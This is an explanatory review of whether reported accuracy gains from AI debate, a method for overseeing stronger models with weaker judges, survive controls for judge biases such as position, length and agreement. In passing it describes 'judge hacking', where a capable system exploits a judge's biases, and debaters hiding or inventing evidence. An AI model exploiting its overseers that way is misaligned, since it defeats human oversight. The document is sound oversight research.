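# Do reported accuracy gains from AI debate survive controls for judge bias?

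## Debate, consultancy and naive judging, and the claims under test

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than whoever is checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Several groups have since tested it with large language models, and some report that judges are right more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser or with no help. But model judges also react to things unrelated to the truth, such as the order and length of the arguments. Part of a reported gain may therefore come from presentation, and it is hard to tell from a headline accuracy figure how much.

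### Why the judge is the weaker party

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if raters can't tell true from false, RLHF trains models to sound truthful, whether or not they are. Rewarding a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the first mistake teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

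Debate gives part of the judge's checking to a second expert, who has a strong incentive to find flaws in the first expert's case. For debate to favour the truth, lying must be harder than refuting a lie, and the judge must notice the refutation. Bias can keep the judge from noticing it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) use the term "judge hacking" for cases where a capable system learns to exploit the judge's prior beliefs and biases.

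To study debate and consultancy, researchers need a judge with less information or ability than the debaters, and questions with known answers. The easiest way is a hidden-text task, in which the debaters can read a source text and the judge sees only the passages they quote. Another way is to use a weaker model as the judge and show everyone the same question.

### The QuALITY task

Much of the evidence comes from QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues used it in their experiment. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of debate between language models, later used it too. Both studies used science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, typically around 5,000 words long. Because the events are made up,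 general knowledge is of little use to the judge.

When the dataset was built, some readers answered each question with unlimited time and others after only 45 seconds with the text. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed reader got it right and found it answerable and unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed readers got it right. The remaining questions have clear answers that take more than a quick look at the text to find.

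Each question came with four options, and the experiments keep the correct answer and the "best distractor", the wrong option that untimed readers found most tempting. This choice matters because models trained to be honest tend to concede when told to defend something plainly false, which reveals the answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that a protocol whose accuracy rises for this reason is useless, since a debater that did not know the truth, or wanted to hide it, would not concede. A long story usually contains enough stray lines to make the best distractor arguable. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the experiments to nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, but generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one, which may have left the wrong side with less evidence to cite.

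### One question under three protocols

Here is an invented question of the same kind: why does a navigator in a story refuse to land her ship on a moon? The two possible answers are that she has worked out that the landing beacon is fake, or that she is afraid of quarantine. The first is correct, but the story mentions quarantine several times.

In naive judging, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. A judge with no knowledge of the story should be right about half the time. If a model does much better than that, the story may have been in its training data, which is quite possible with public-domain texts, or the wording of the options may hint at the correct answer. Naive judging therefore serves as a lower baseline for the comparison and a check for contamination.

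In debate, one copy of a model defends the beacon and another defends quarantine. Both have the full story. Khan and colleagues ran three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. In the first round, one debater might quote the navigator timing the beacon's flashes, while the other quotes her remark about a crew that spent a year in isolation. In the second, each can challenge the other's evidence. After the last round, the judge reads the whole transcript and chooses an answer.

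In consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser. The experimenters tell the consultant to argue for, say, quarantine, and the judge questions it over several rounds without knowing whether the consultant was assigned the right answer. Nobody has a reason to mention the other answer, the beacon. In a separate run on the same question, the consultant argues for the beacon instead. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, with a single unreliable expert and no one to contradict it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer exactly half the time so that the judge would start from even odds, as in a debate.

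Both baselines have weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that beating it only shows that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They also object to naive judging as a baseline on hidden-text tasks, because the unaided judge has less information than the judge of a debate. A consultant that chooses its own answer is a harder baseline to beat, as is giving the judge two one-sided cases instead of one.

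The hidden-text version also relies on a check that quotations are genuine. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, when a debater marks a passage as a quotation, a program strips its punctuation and capitals and looks for an exact match in the story. The program labels the passage as verified if it finds a match and unverified otherwise, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Michael and colleagues instead highlighted genuine excerpts in yellow, and limited each debater to 250 characters of quotation per turn.

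The tool checks only whether the words are in the story, not what they mean or what the debater left out, so the line about the isolated crew would pass. The check is still very important. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verifiable evidence, because without it the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not find out.

### Judge accuracy

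Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. For debate, Khan and colleagues measure it on matches between two copies of the same model, so that neither side wins by being the better model. For consultancy they take the mean of two figures:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant is right + accuracy when the consultant is wrong)

The two figures are averaged because a judge in real use would not know whether the consultant was arguing for the right or the wrong answer. The first figure alone would overstate accuracy under consultancy, and the second alone would understate it. Khan and colleagues assigned answers at random, so some of their human judges got more consultants arguing for wrong answers than others did. Weighting the two figures equally also corrects for this imbalance.

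It helps to rewrite the formula. Let *a* be how often the judge sides with a consultant who is right, and *b* how often it sides with one who is wrong. The judge is correct in the first case when it agrees and in the second when it disagrees, so

accuracy = ½ × (*a* + 1 − *b*) = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*)

A judge that always agrees with the consultant has *a* = *b* = 1 and scores 50%. A judge that agrees with 90% of right consultants and 60% of wrong ones scores 65%, and so does a judge that agrees with 70% and 40%. Accuracy depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, so a judge's general willingness to agree does not affect it.

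A judge's bias toward agreeing no longer cancels out once the adviser picks its own answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, a judge that always agrees scores 80% without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues let their advisers choose, so they avoid plain accuracy as their main measure.

### The biases and their controls

Five habits of judges matter for these comparisons.

- Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual control is order swapping, which means judging each item twice with the two sides exchanged and averaging the results. A stricter one is consistency filtering, which keeps only the items on which the judge picks the same answer both times.
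- Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer arguments whatever their quality, and the control is length matching, which holds word counts equal between sides or between protocols.
- Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text that it, or a close relative of it, wrote. Having copies of one model argue both sides takes away its chance to tip the verdict.
- Overconfidence means that a judge's stated probabilities run ahead of how often it is right, and a calibration check compares the two.
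- Agreement bias is a tendency to side with a lone adviser more often than the adviser is right. Averaging over right and wrong assignments deals with some of it, and double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate one-sided case for each answer, removes the lone adviser altogether.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which human judges were also swayed. Rhetorical devices, including padding, moved their verdicts towards the side that used them.

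Judge bias can make debate look better or worse than it is. For example, if a judge leans towards whichever answer it sees first, and the correct answer comes first half the time, the bias mostly adds errors and understates debate's accuracy. A bias inflates the reported gain when it happens to line up with the correct answer, or when it lowers the baseline's accuracy more than debate's. Consultancy is open to the second problem because its judge hears only one side. The direction of the error therefore has to be worked out from the details of each experiment, including the order in which the answers were shown.

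### The claims

Five claims recur in this literature, and they don't stand or fall together.

1. With a model as judge, debate gives higher judge accuracy than assigned consultancy. Khan and colleagues make this claim for QuALITY, and Kenton and colleagues for a wider range of tasks.
2. With a model as judge, debate also beats naive judging.
3. Both advantages hold without a hidden text, for example on a mathematics or logic problem that the judge can read as well as the debaters can. Kenton and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to the real problem, since future systems will differ from their supervisors in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to documents.
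4. Both advantages hold when the judges are people. Michael and colleagues tested human judges with human debaters as well as with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used AI debaters.
5. Training debaters to win makes their judges more accurate. The title of *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is the claim itself. Khan and colleagues tested something weaker, in which a second model picks the most persuasive of up to 32 drafts and the debater itself stays as it was.

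### What published figures can settle

Testing these claims by applying the controls to every verdict from every study would be natural, but it requires item-level data, and papers mostly print averages. For each question, the data would need to include the judge's choice, the order of presentation, the number of words read before the verdict and the judge's stated confidence.

Averages still show which controls an experiment already had, and a reader can use them to recompute consultancy accuracy with equal weights or to work out how large a bias would have to be to eliminate a given gain. They can also reveal errors. Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, reran the code that Khan and colleagues released on 40 questions and reports an average consultancy accuracy of 57.5%. But the table containing that figure also shows that the judge was right 39 times out of 40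 with correct consultants and 13 times out of 40 with incorrect ones, which averages to 65%. The correction reduces debate's lead over consultancy in that small run from 25 points to 17.5.

Consistency filtering can't be done from average scores, because it depends on which verdicts flipped when the answers were reordered. Suppose a judge scores 80% with the answers in one order and 70% in the other. The average is 75%, but accuracy on the items that pass the filter could be anything from 78% to 100%, depending on how the errors overlap. Mean word counts can show that two protocols were matched on length overall, but not whether the longer argument tended to win within individual debates. Separate corrections for order and length can't simply be added up, since the same verdicts may be sensitive to both. The error bars are also rougher than they need to be, because the protocols often share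 questions and a proper test would compare them question by question.

No published study appears to have reanalysed the main results with all of these controls together. The nearest thing is a discussion under a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *When does debate help a weak judge*, where Elasky and colleagues presented their findings. Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study, objected that their chosen score is higher for judges whose verdicts are evenly split, which could favour debate over consultancy even if both judges were guessing. Elasky and colleagues then recomputed the comparison from their own verdicts with plain accuracy, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on right and wrong proposals) and Youden's J, a statistic that is zero for any judge that guesses at random. This addresses agreement bias but does not control for position, since the critic's speech always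 comes after the proposer's when the two speak in the same round.

The other candidates are new experiments. Fleming generated new debates, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a different metric and tried it on their own data. Carro and colleagues ran a new study with new questions, in which they swapped argument order, limited each turn to 100 words and recorded what each judge believed beforehand. Some of the material for a more thorough analysis already exists. Michael and colleagues released a dataset of their debates, and Carro and colleagues put the data and code for all their experiments online.

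## What order swapping and consistency filtering do to an accuracy figure

The effect of position bias on accuracy depends on how often the correct answer comes first. A judge that ignores the arguments and always picks the first answer scores 50% if the correct answer comes first on half of the questions, and 100% if it comes first on all of them.

Most judges are only partly biased. Suppose a judge picks the first position on a share *p* of the questions, regardless of the arguments. On the rest it weighs the arguments and is right with probability *q*. With correct answers balanced across the two positions,

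accuracy = ½ × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*

With *p* = 30% and *q* = 80%, the judge scores 71%, 9 points less than it would without the bias. If the correct answer always came first, all the biased verdicts would count as correct and the score would be 86%.

When the order is balanced, position bias can hide a gain in accuracy but can't create one, because a judge that learns nothing from the debate stays at 50% however strongly it favours the first position. Position bias may still inflate the gap between protocols. A judge without a transcript probably relies on position more than a judge with one, which lowers the naive score and makes debate's lead look bigger. Whether that is an artefact is debatable, since the purpose of debate is to give the judge information to use.

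In real debates, judges' accuracy can differ greatly between the two speaking orders. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experimenters balanced the speaking order, so these figures average to about 52%. If the true side had always spoken first, the same judges would have scored 63%. In the 72 debates without added rhetorical manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

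### Averaging the two orders

Order swapping balances answer letters and speaking order on every question. For the question about the navigator, the judge first reads the debate with the beacon as answer A and its defender speaking first, then reads the same debate with quarantine as answer A and that defender first. Khan and colleagues swap transcripts this way, exchanging the answer letters and the order of the arguments within each round. Their format suits the procedure because the two debaters write simultaneously and each sees a version of the transcript with its own arguments first. What a debater writes therefore doesn't depend on where the judge will see it.

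A small model shows what the second reading can recover. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a verdict is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 1 to about 73% and 3 to about 95%. Let *s* be the log-odds of a correct verdict from the arguments alone, and *b* the pull of the first position, which is negative for a judge that prefers the second. Then

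log-odds with the correct answer first = *s* + *b*

log-odds with the correct answer second = *s* − *b*

The average of the two is *s*, so the bias cancels. This works even if *b* varies between questions, as long as it is the same size in both readings of each question.

Averaging probabilities or verdicts works less well. Suppose *s* = 1 and *b* = 2. The judge gives the correct answer a probability of 95% in one order and 27% in the other. Averaging the log-odds gives 1, or 73%, which is what an unbiased judge would have said. Averaging the probabilities gives only 61%. Averaging the verdicts gives 50%, because the judge picks the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. In general, the averaged probability is

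½ + ½ × sinh(*s*) / (cosh(*s*) + cosh(*b*))

The bias appears only in the denominator, so a larger *b* moves the result closer to 50% but never across it. On a question where the arguments mislead the judge and *s* is negative, a larger *b* therefore raises accuracy, for example from near 0% to about 50%. A bias that mostly affected such questions could raise a judge's total score a little.

Averaging log-odds requires the probabilities that the judge model assigns to each answer, which many AI companies don't provide. Most studies therefore average verdicts. This stops position bias from raising the score, but the errors the bias causes still count.

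If the experimenter combines the two readings into a single verdict, for instance by adding up the log-odds, the judge gets a second vote, and some of its random errors cancel along with the bias. Extra votes don't help every protocol equally. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy rose by 4 points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Comparing a two-reading debate verdict with a one-reading baseline would count the benefit of voting as a benefit of debate, so the baseline needs a second reading too. Scoring the two readings separately and averaging the scores avoids this problem.

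### Keeping only the consistent verdicts

In the log-odds model, a judge that always picks the likelier answer flips (changes its verdict with the order) when |*b*| > |*s*|. Consistency filtering therefore removes the questions on which the judge finds the arguments weak or evenly matched.

There is some evidence that swapping the order changes a judge's verdict more often when the two texts are close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used pairs of texts that teachers had compared for how easily students would understand them, and found position bias mostly on pairs that the teachers' rankings placed close together. Similar wording is a poor guide to which pairs are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had models compare summaries of news articles. The pairs on which a judge's verdict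 changed were barely more alike in wording than the others, with average similarity scores of 0.876 and 0.868. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't see much difference in quality.

The filter removes different questions under each protocol, so it can change a comparison in either direction. This table uses invented numbers for 100 questions, each judged in both orders under each protocol.

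| Protocol | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Flipped | Averaged accuracy | Questions kept | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 62 | 14 | 24 | 74% | 76 | 81.6% |
| Consultancy | 44 | 36 | 20 | 54% | 80 | 55% |
| Naive judging | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 40 | 75% |

A flipped question is one the judge gets right in one order and wrong in the other, so it counts as half correct in the averaged figure. For debate, the judge is right in both orders on 62 of 100 questions and flips on 24, so the averaged figure is 62 + 12 = 74%. Filtering removes the 24 flipped questions, which leaves 62 correct out of 76, or about 82%.

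Filtering widens debate's lead over consultancy from 20 points to 26.6 but shrinks its lead over naive judging from 14 points to 6.6. Naive judging gains so much because the filter drops the 60 questions on which the judge flips, leaving 40 on which it did fairly well. Someone could therefore use the same filtered figures to make debate look good against consultancy or useless against naive judging.

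A simple formula connects the two kinds of accuracy. If *k* is the share of questions kept, then

filtered accuracy − ½ = (averaged accuracy − ½) / *k*

For naive judging, dividing the 10-point lead over chance by 0.4 gives 25 points, so filtered accuracy is 75%. A paper that reports filtered accuracy should therefore also report *k*, so that readers can recover the averaged figure. Without *k*, readers can't tell whether the judge is right on three quarters of all questions, or changes its answer on nearly all of them when the order is swapped and is right on three quarters of the rest.

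Filtering can also leave unequal numbers of right and wrong consultants. Suppose 50 of the 100 consultancies have a right consultant and 50 have a wrong one. With right consultants, the judge is right in both orders 38 times, wrong in both 4 times and flips 8 times. With wrong consultants, the figures are 6, 32 and 12. These add up to the consultancy row in the table, but the filter keeps 42 cases with a right consultant and 38 with a wrong one. Filtering each group separately and averaging the two accuracies gives 53.1% instead of 55%. The difference is small here, but it would grow if the judge flipped much more often with one kind of consultant.

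Order swapping and filtering also change the uncertainty. Two readings of the same debate are not independent, so Kenton and colleagues average each pair before calculating error bars. For the debate row in the table, this gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. Treating the readings as 200 separate questions would understate it at 3.1 points. The filtered figure for naive judging is based on 40 questions and has a standard error of nearly 7 points, which is larger than debate's remaining lead.

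### Two tests of position bias in debate

Khan and colleagues checked their judges on 47 questions and found GPT-3.5-Turbo the most sensitive to position under every protocol. They had expected GPT-4-Turbo's confidence to be near 50% when it reversed its decision, as the log-odds model would imply if the bias were modest. Its confidence was lower on average in these cases, but in a quarter of them it stayed above 98%.

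A probability of 98% corresponds to log-odds of about 3.9. If the judge was that sure in both orders, *b* must have been larger than 3.9 on those questions, enough to override quite strong evidence. This doesn't fit well with the idea that position only breaks ties. However, an overconfident judge's log-odds are inflated, which would make both *s* and *b* look larger than they should. Another model, GPT-4-Base, was so biased that it always chose answer A. Order swapping would give such a judge an accuracy of exactly 50%, and consistency filtering would leave no questions.

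To test for position bias, Kenton and colleagues compared judging each question in one order with judging it in both. Using both orders did not significantly change mean accuracy and slightly reduced variance. They concluded that randomising the order is enough, whereas Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate twice.

Kenton and colleagues report in a footnote, citing private communication, that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first in their single-order runs. This explains much of the disagreement. In that setup, a bias towards the first answer raises a judge's accuracy, and order swapping removes the gain. Kenton and colleagues randomised which answer came first, so the bias was already balanced on average before they added the second order. By the arithmetic above, adding it should not change mean accuracy, however biased the judge is. Their result supports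 randomising the order to avoid inflated scores, but it is not evidence that position bias is harmless.

Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured one position. The average position of the chosen answer should be 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 2, but it departed further from 1.5 in debate than in the other protocols. Using both orders did not change these averages. This suggests that position bias makes judges lose more correct verdicts in debate than in the other protocols. If so, the published figures somewhat understate debate's advantage. The number of verdicts lost also depends on how strong the arguments are, so the average position alone isn't enough to confirm this.

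Khan and colleagues' main model-judge results use both orders, so the footnote doesn't undermine them. It matters for any figure from a single-order run, even one that uses the same setup.

The two groups also use both orders differently. Khan and colleagues keep the same debate and change only how they present it to the judge, so if the judge is deterministic, any flip in the verdict is due to presentation. Kenton and colleagues generate a new debate for the reversed order. The verdict can then change because the debaters chose other quotations or missed a rebuttal they made the first time. Regenerating is a reasonable way to average out luck in the debating, but a flip between two different debates is weak evidence of position bias. Consistency filtering on regenerated debates would remove questions where the debaters were erratic as well as those where the judge was.

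### Position bias in more recent judge models

Both tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results may not hold for newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models on standard sets of paired answers. It measured bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, the distance ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models generally did better than small ones, but GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points.

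This measure can miss a lot of flipping, since flips towards the first position and flips towards the second cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted flips for 16 of the models. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on the harder set. JudgeBench is closer to a debate judge's task. At an averaged accuracy of 75%, a flip rate of 17% would mean a filtered accuracy of about 80%.

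Other recent studies found much higher rates.

- *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of answer pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen 3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges had an average swap error of 31.4%, and the best of them still had 24.4%.
- Zarei and colleagues forced their four judges to choose between summaries of matched length and found flip rates from 24% to 53%.
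- On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini flipped on 78.7% of the pairs.

A judge that changes its answer when the order is swapped is right in only one of the two orders, so a judge that flips on 78.7% of questions can't average more than about 61%, even if it gets all the others right. None of these studies had models judge debates, and flip rates depend heavily on how closely matched the pairs are. Still, debate experiments deliberately use weaker models as judges, and many of the worst flip rates come from small or cheap models.

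A model's bias on one task is also a poor guide to its bias on another. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split. *BayesJudge* (2026), which estimates a separate position term for each judge from swapped pairs of summaries, found that the same model strongly preferred the second position. In 908 order-sensitive cases, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first only once.

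The direction of the bias can depend on the prompt's layout. Zarei and colleagues placed the source article either before or after the two summaries, and their judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 stuck to the first position 52 times as often as to the second. With the article last, it stuck to the second position 3.6 times as often as to the first. Debate, consultancy and naive judging use different prompts, so experimenters would have to measure the bias separately in each.

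Checking that a judge gives the same verdict when asked again in the same order does not help either. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest score of any judge on that kind of reliability (0.992) but also the largest position bias. The tests switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so a judge that reasons before answering may do better. Zarei and colleagues found that asking the judge to assess each criterion first, and allowing "equal" as a verdict, reduced order disagreement by 44% to 65%. A debate judge could also be allowed to answer "equal", which would count as half a correct answer.

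### Formats with a fixed speaking order

Order swapping works only if the transcript still makes sense when the sides trade places. That is usually true of simultaneous debates but not of sequential ones, where the second speaker replies to what the first has just said. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran both kinds on 145 subjective questions. They swapped the arguments in the simultaneous debates, but in the sequential ones they could only alternate which model opened, because swapping would have put replies before the statements they answered.

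In the sequential format, their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the second debater far more often than chance would explain in five of the six model pairings. Part of this may be position bias, but the second debater also has a real advantage, because it gets one more chance to rebut and nobody answers its last speech. If the correct side speaks second half the time, this advantage helps the correct side about as often as it hurts it, so mean accuracy hardly changes. This is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' finding of no significant difference in accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates.

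The problem is most severe when one side always speaks last. In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, one model proposes an answer, another criticises it, and the judge decides whether to accept it. If the criticism came first, the judge would read objections to a solution it hasn't seen. Rewriting the criticism to stand alone would change the argument, so the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of position.

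An experimenter can still swap parts of the presentation, such as the order in which the judge's prompt lists the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". They can also rerun the question with the first model proposing the opposite answer, but that produces a new debate and forces a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen. Neither method separates a preference for the last speaker from a preference for critics, because the last speaker is always the critic. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports an unexplained bias of this kind. Its jury of AI models gave the Opposition side 71.7% of the debates, although the topics were deliberately balanced.

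Elasky and colleagues also calculated balanced accuracy, which offers partial protection because a judge that always sides with the critic scores only 50%. But right and wrong proposals come from different questions, and the wrong ones may be harder to assess. No question appears in both orders, so there are no flips to count and no way to estimate *b* for a given question. A preference for the last speaker could also offset the judge's tendency to agree with the proposer. The judge's verdicts would then look more even-handed than in consultancy, even though it had not checked the answers any better.

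## Matching argument length and debater identity

Swapping the order of two arguments doesn't correct for a judge that favours the longer one. Length can distort results in two ways. One debater may write more than the other, which affects who wins. A debate may also give the judge more text than a consultancy because two models are writing, which affects the comparison between the protocols. A limit of 150 words per speaker per round deals with the first problem but not the second, since the judge of a debate still reads twice as much.

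The damage within debates depends on how often the correct side is the longer one. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. If *w* is the share of debates in which the correct side wrote more, then

accuracy = mean of the two accuracies + (*w* − ½) × length bias

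Suppose a judge is right 85% of the time when the correct side writes more and 65% of the time when it writes less. The judge's overall accuracy is 75% if the correct side writes more in half of the debates, but 79% if it writes more in 70% of them.

### How Khan and colleagues limited length

In one method for improving their debaters, Khan and colleagues had a second model criticise a draft, which the debater then revised. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer, so it wasn't clear whether the criticism or the extra length had helped.

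A tournament between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 debaters tested whether argument length mattered. The debaters were told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and GPT-4-Turbo judged their debates on 291 questions. They were rated using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Debaters with longer arguments received higher ratings.

The ratings alone don't show that judges preferred long arguments to shorter, more truthful ones, which is how Khan and colleagues interpreted them. Each debater argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer, and a judge who picks a long argument for the correct answer hasn't made a mistake. Longer arguments also have room for more quotations. The tournament results are a good reason to control length, but they don't show how many of the extra wins were undeserved.

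Their control has several steps.

1. The prompt asks debaters for 100 words per argument and consultants for 200.
2. Models often miss such targets (Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many), so the program requests three candidates for every draft it needs.
3. The program rejects candidates outside the accepted range, which is 70 to 150 words for debaters and 140 to 300 for consultants.
4. If too few candidates pass, the program makes up the number with rejected ones and truncates any that are too long. If the cut falls inside a quotation, the program closes the quotation so that the quote checker can still process it.
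5. Where the experiment uses several drafts, a preference model picks the most persuasive.

Both protocols allow up to 900 words over three rounds, as six debater arguments of up to 150 words each or three consultant arguments of up to 300. Both also have a target of 600 words in total.

These limits are fairly loose. One debater can write 150 words and the other 70, and both arguments will pass. Truncation also can't lengthen a draft that is too short. In practice, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the arguments for the main results, stayed close to 100 words.

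Matching the total word limit also doesn't match the limit for each answer. A debate judge reads up to 450 words for each answer, while a consultancy judge reads up to 900 for one answer and none for the other. If longer arguments are more persuasive regardless of quality, this makes a consultant arguing for the wrong answer harder to resist. Limiting the consultant to 450 words would match the limit per answer, but the consultancy judge would then read half as much text as the debate judge.

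Khan and colleagues also tested model judges on debates of up to six rounds. Judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and the weaker judges got worse as the debate went on. A two-round debate has at most 600 words, so judges did no worse with a third less text than the standard format allows. The amount of text therefore probably doesn't explain debate's lead over a 900-word consultancy. Consultancy did improve with more rounds, though, so a short consultancy would be an unfairly weak baseline.

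### Two small experiments on people

Khan and colleagues also tested length in two of the trials that preceded their main human experiment. In their plot of the results, debate beats consultancy in every trial that included both. The sample sizes roughly indicate what size of effect each trial could have detected.

The first trial compared short arguments (80 to 110 words) with long ones (300 to 350), using 578 judgements on 32 questions. If the judgements were split evenly between debate and consultancy at each length, each group had about 145. At around 88% accuracy, the level people reached with debate in the main experiment, the difference between short and long debates would have a standard error of 3.8 points. The trial would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 11 to 13 points. It would probably have missed a difference of 5 points, which is half of debate's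 lead over consultancy in the main experiment.

This trial did not yet equalise word counts between protocols, so its most useful comparison is between short debates (at most 660 words over three rounds) and long consultancies (at least 900 words). If judges were more accurate after the short debates, extra text could not be the reason.

The second trial compared the protocols directly. Consultants could write 300 words per round and debaters 150 each, and judges gave 318 verdicts on 16 questions. If the verdicts were split evenly between the protocols and accuracy matched the main experiment (88% for debate and 78% for consultancy), the standard error of the difference would be about 4.2 points, and the trial would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting a 10-point lead. That estimate may be optimistic, because about ten people judged each question under each protocol and some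 questions are harder than others.

The trial also had no version with unequal lengths on the same questions, so it can't show how much of debate's earlier lead came from longer transcripts. The main experiment is stronger evidence that people do better with debate when the word limits match, since it used the same limits and collected 953 judgements on 47 questions.

### Hard limits and statistical adjustment

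Researchers can also let models write freely and correct for length afterwards. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that scores chatbots by how often a GPT-4 judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's. Without this adjustment, asking the baseline model to be concise lowered its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking it for detail raised the rate to 64.3%.

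Their correction is a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

log-odds of preferring the model = model term + instruction term + *φ* × tanh(Δ / *σ*)

Here Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word matters less as the gap grows. Setting Δ to zero gives the predicted preference for answers of equal length. With this correction, the concise and detailed versions scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of chatbots and a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

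The same method could estimate debate accuracy at equal length, with Δ as the correct side's word count minus the other side's. This would require the word counts and verdict for each debate, and enough debates in which the correct side wrote less. It would not help compare protocols, because a lone consultant has no opponent whose word count could be subtracted.

Regression can also attribute losses to an argument's length when the real cause is its weakness. When Dubois and colleagues cut a model's poor answers down to a few characters, adjustment raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Restricting the size of *φ* lowered the adjusted score to 12.2%. A debater that writes less when it has little evidence would create the same problem unintentionally.

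More recent work shows that hard length limits need enforcement. When Zarei and colleagues asked four models for summaries of a given length, the share of first drafts within 10% of the target ranged from 7% to 60%. They counted the words, told the model how far off it was and had it rewrite the summary until it complied, which worked for all but 4 of 800 summaries. With this control, the longer summary's win rate fell from 74% to 57% in comparisons where the judge chose a side. The method matches lengths more closely than rejecting drafts does, but repeated rewriting may change what the text says.

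The strength of verbosity bias in current models is unclear. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 judges comparing chatbot answers, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011. Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 in summaries they collected before controlling length. Both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so the bias must depend partly on the texts and the prompt. As with position, judges may rely on length more when the texts are close in quality. Debates between copies of one model may often be close, so the low figures for chatbot answers aren't a good reason to drop word limits.

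### When length carries evidence

A longer argument may win because it contains more evidence. On a hidden-text task, the correct side will often have more good passages to quote. If that is why it writes more, adjusting for length removes part of the benefit debate is supposed to provide. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who concluded that longer chatbot answers win mainly because they contain more information.

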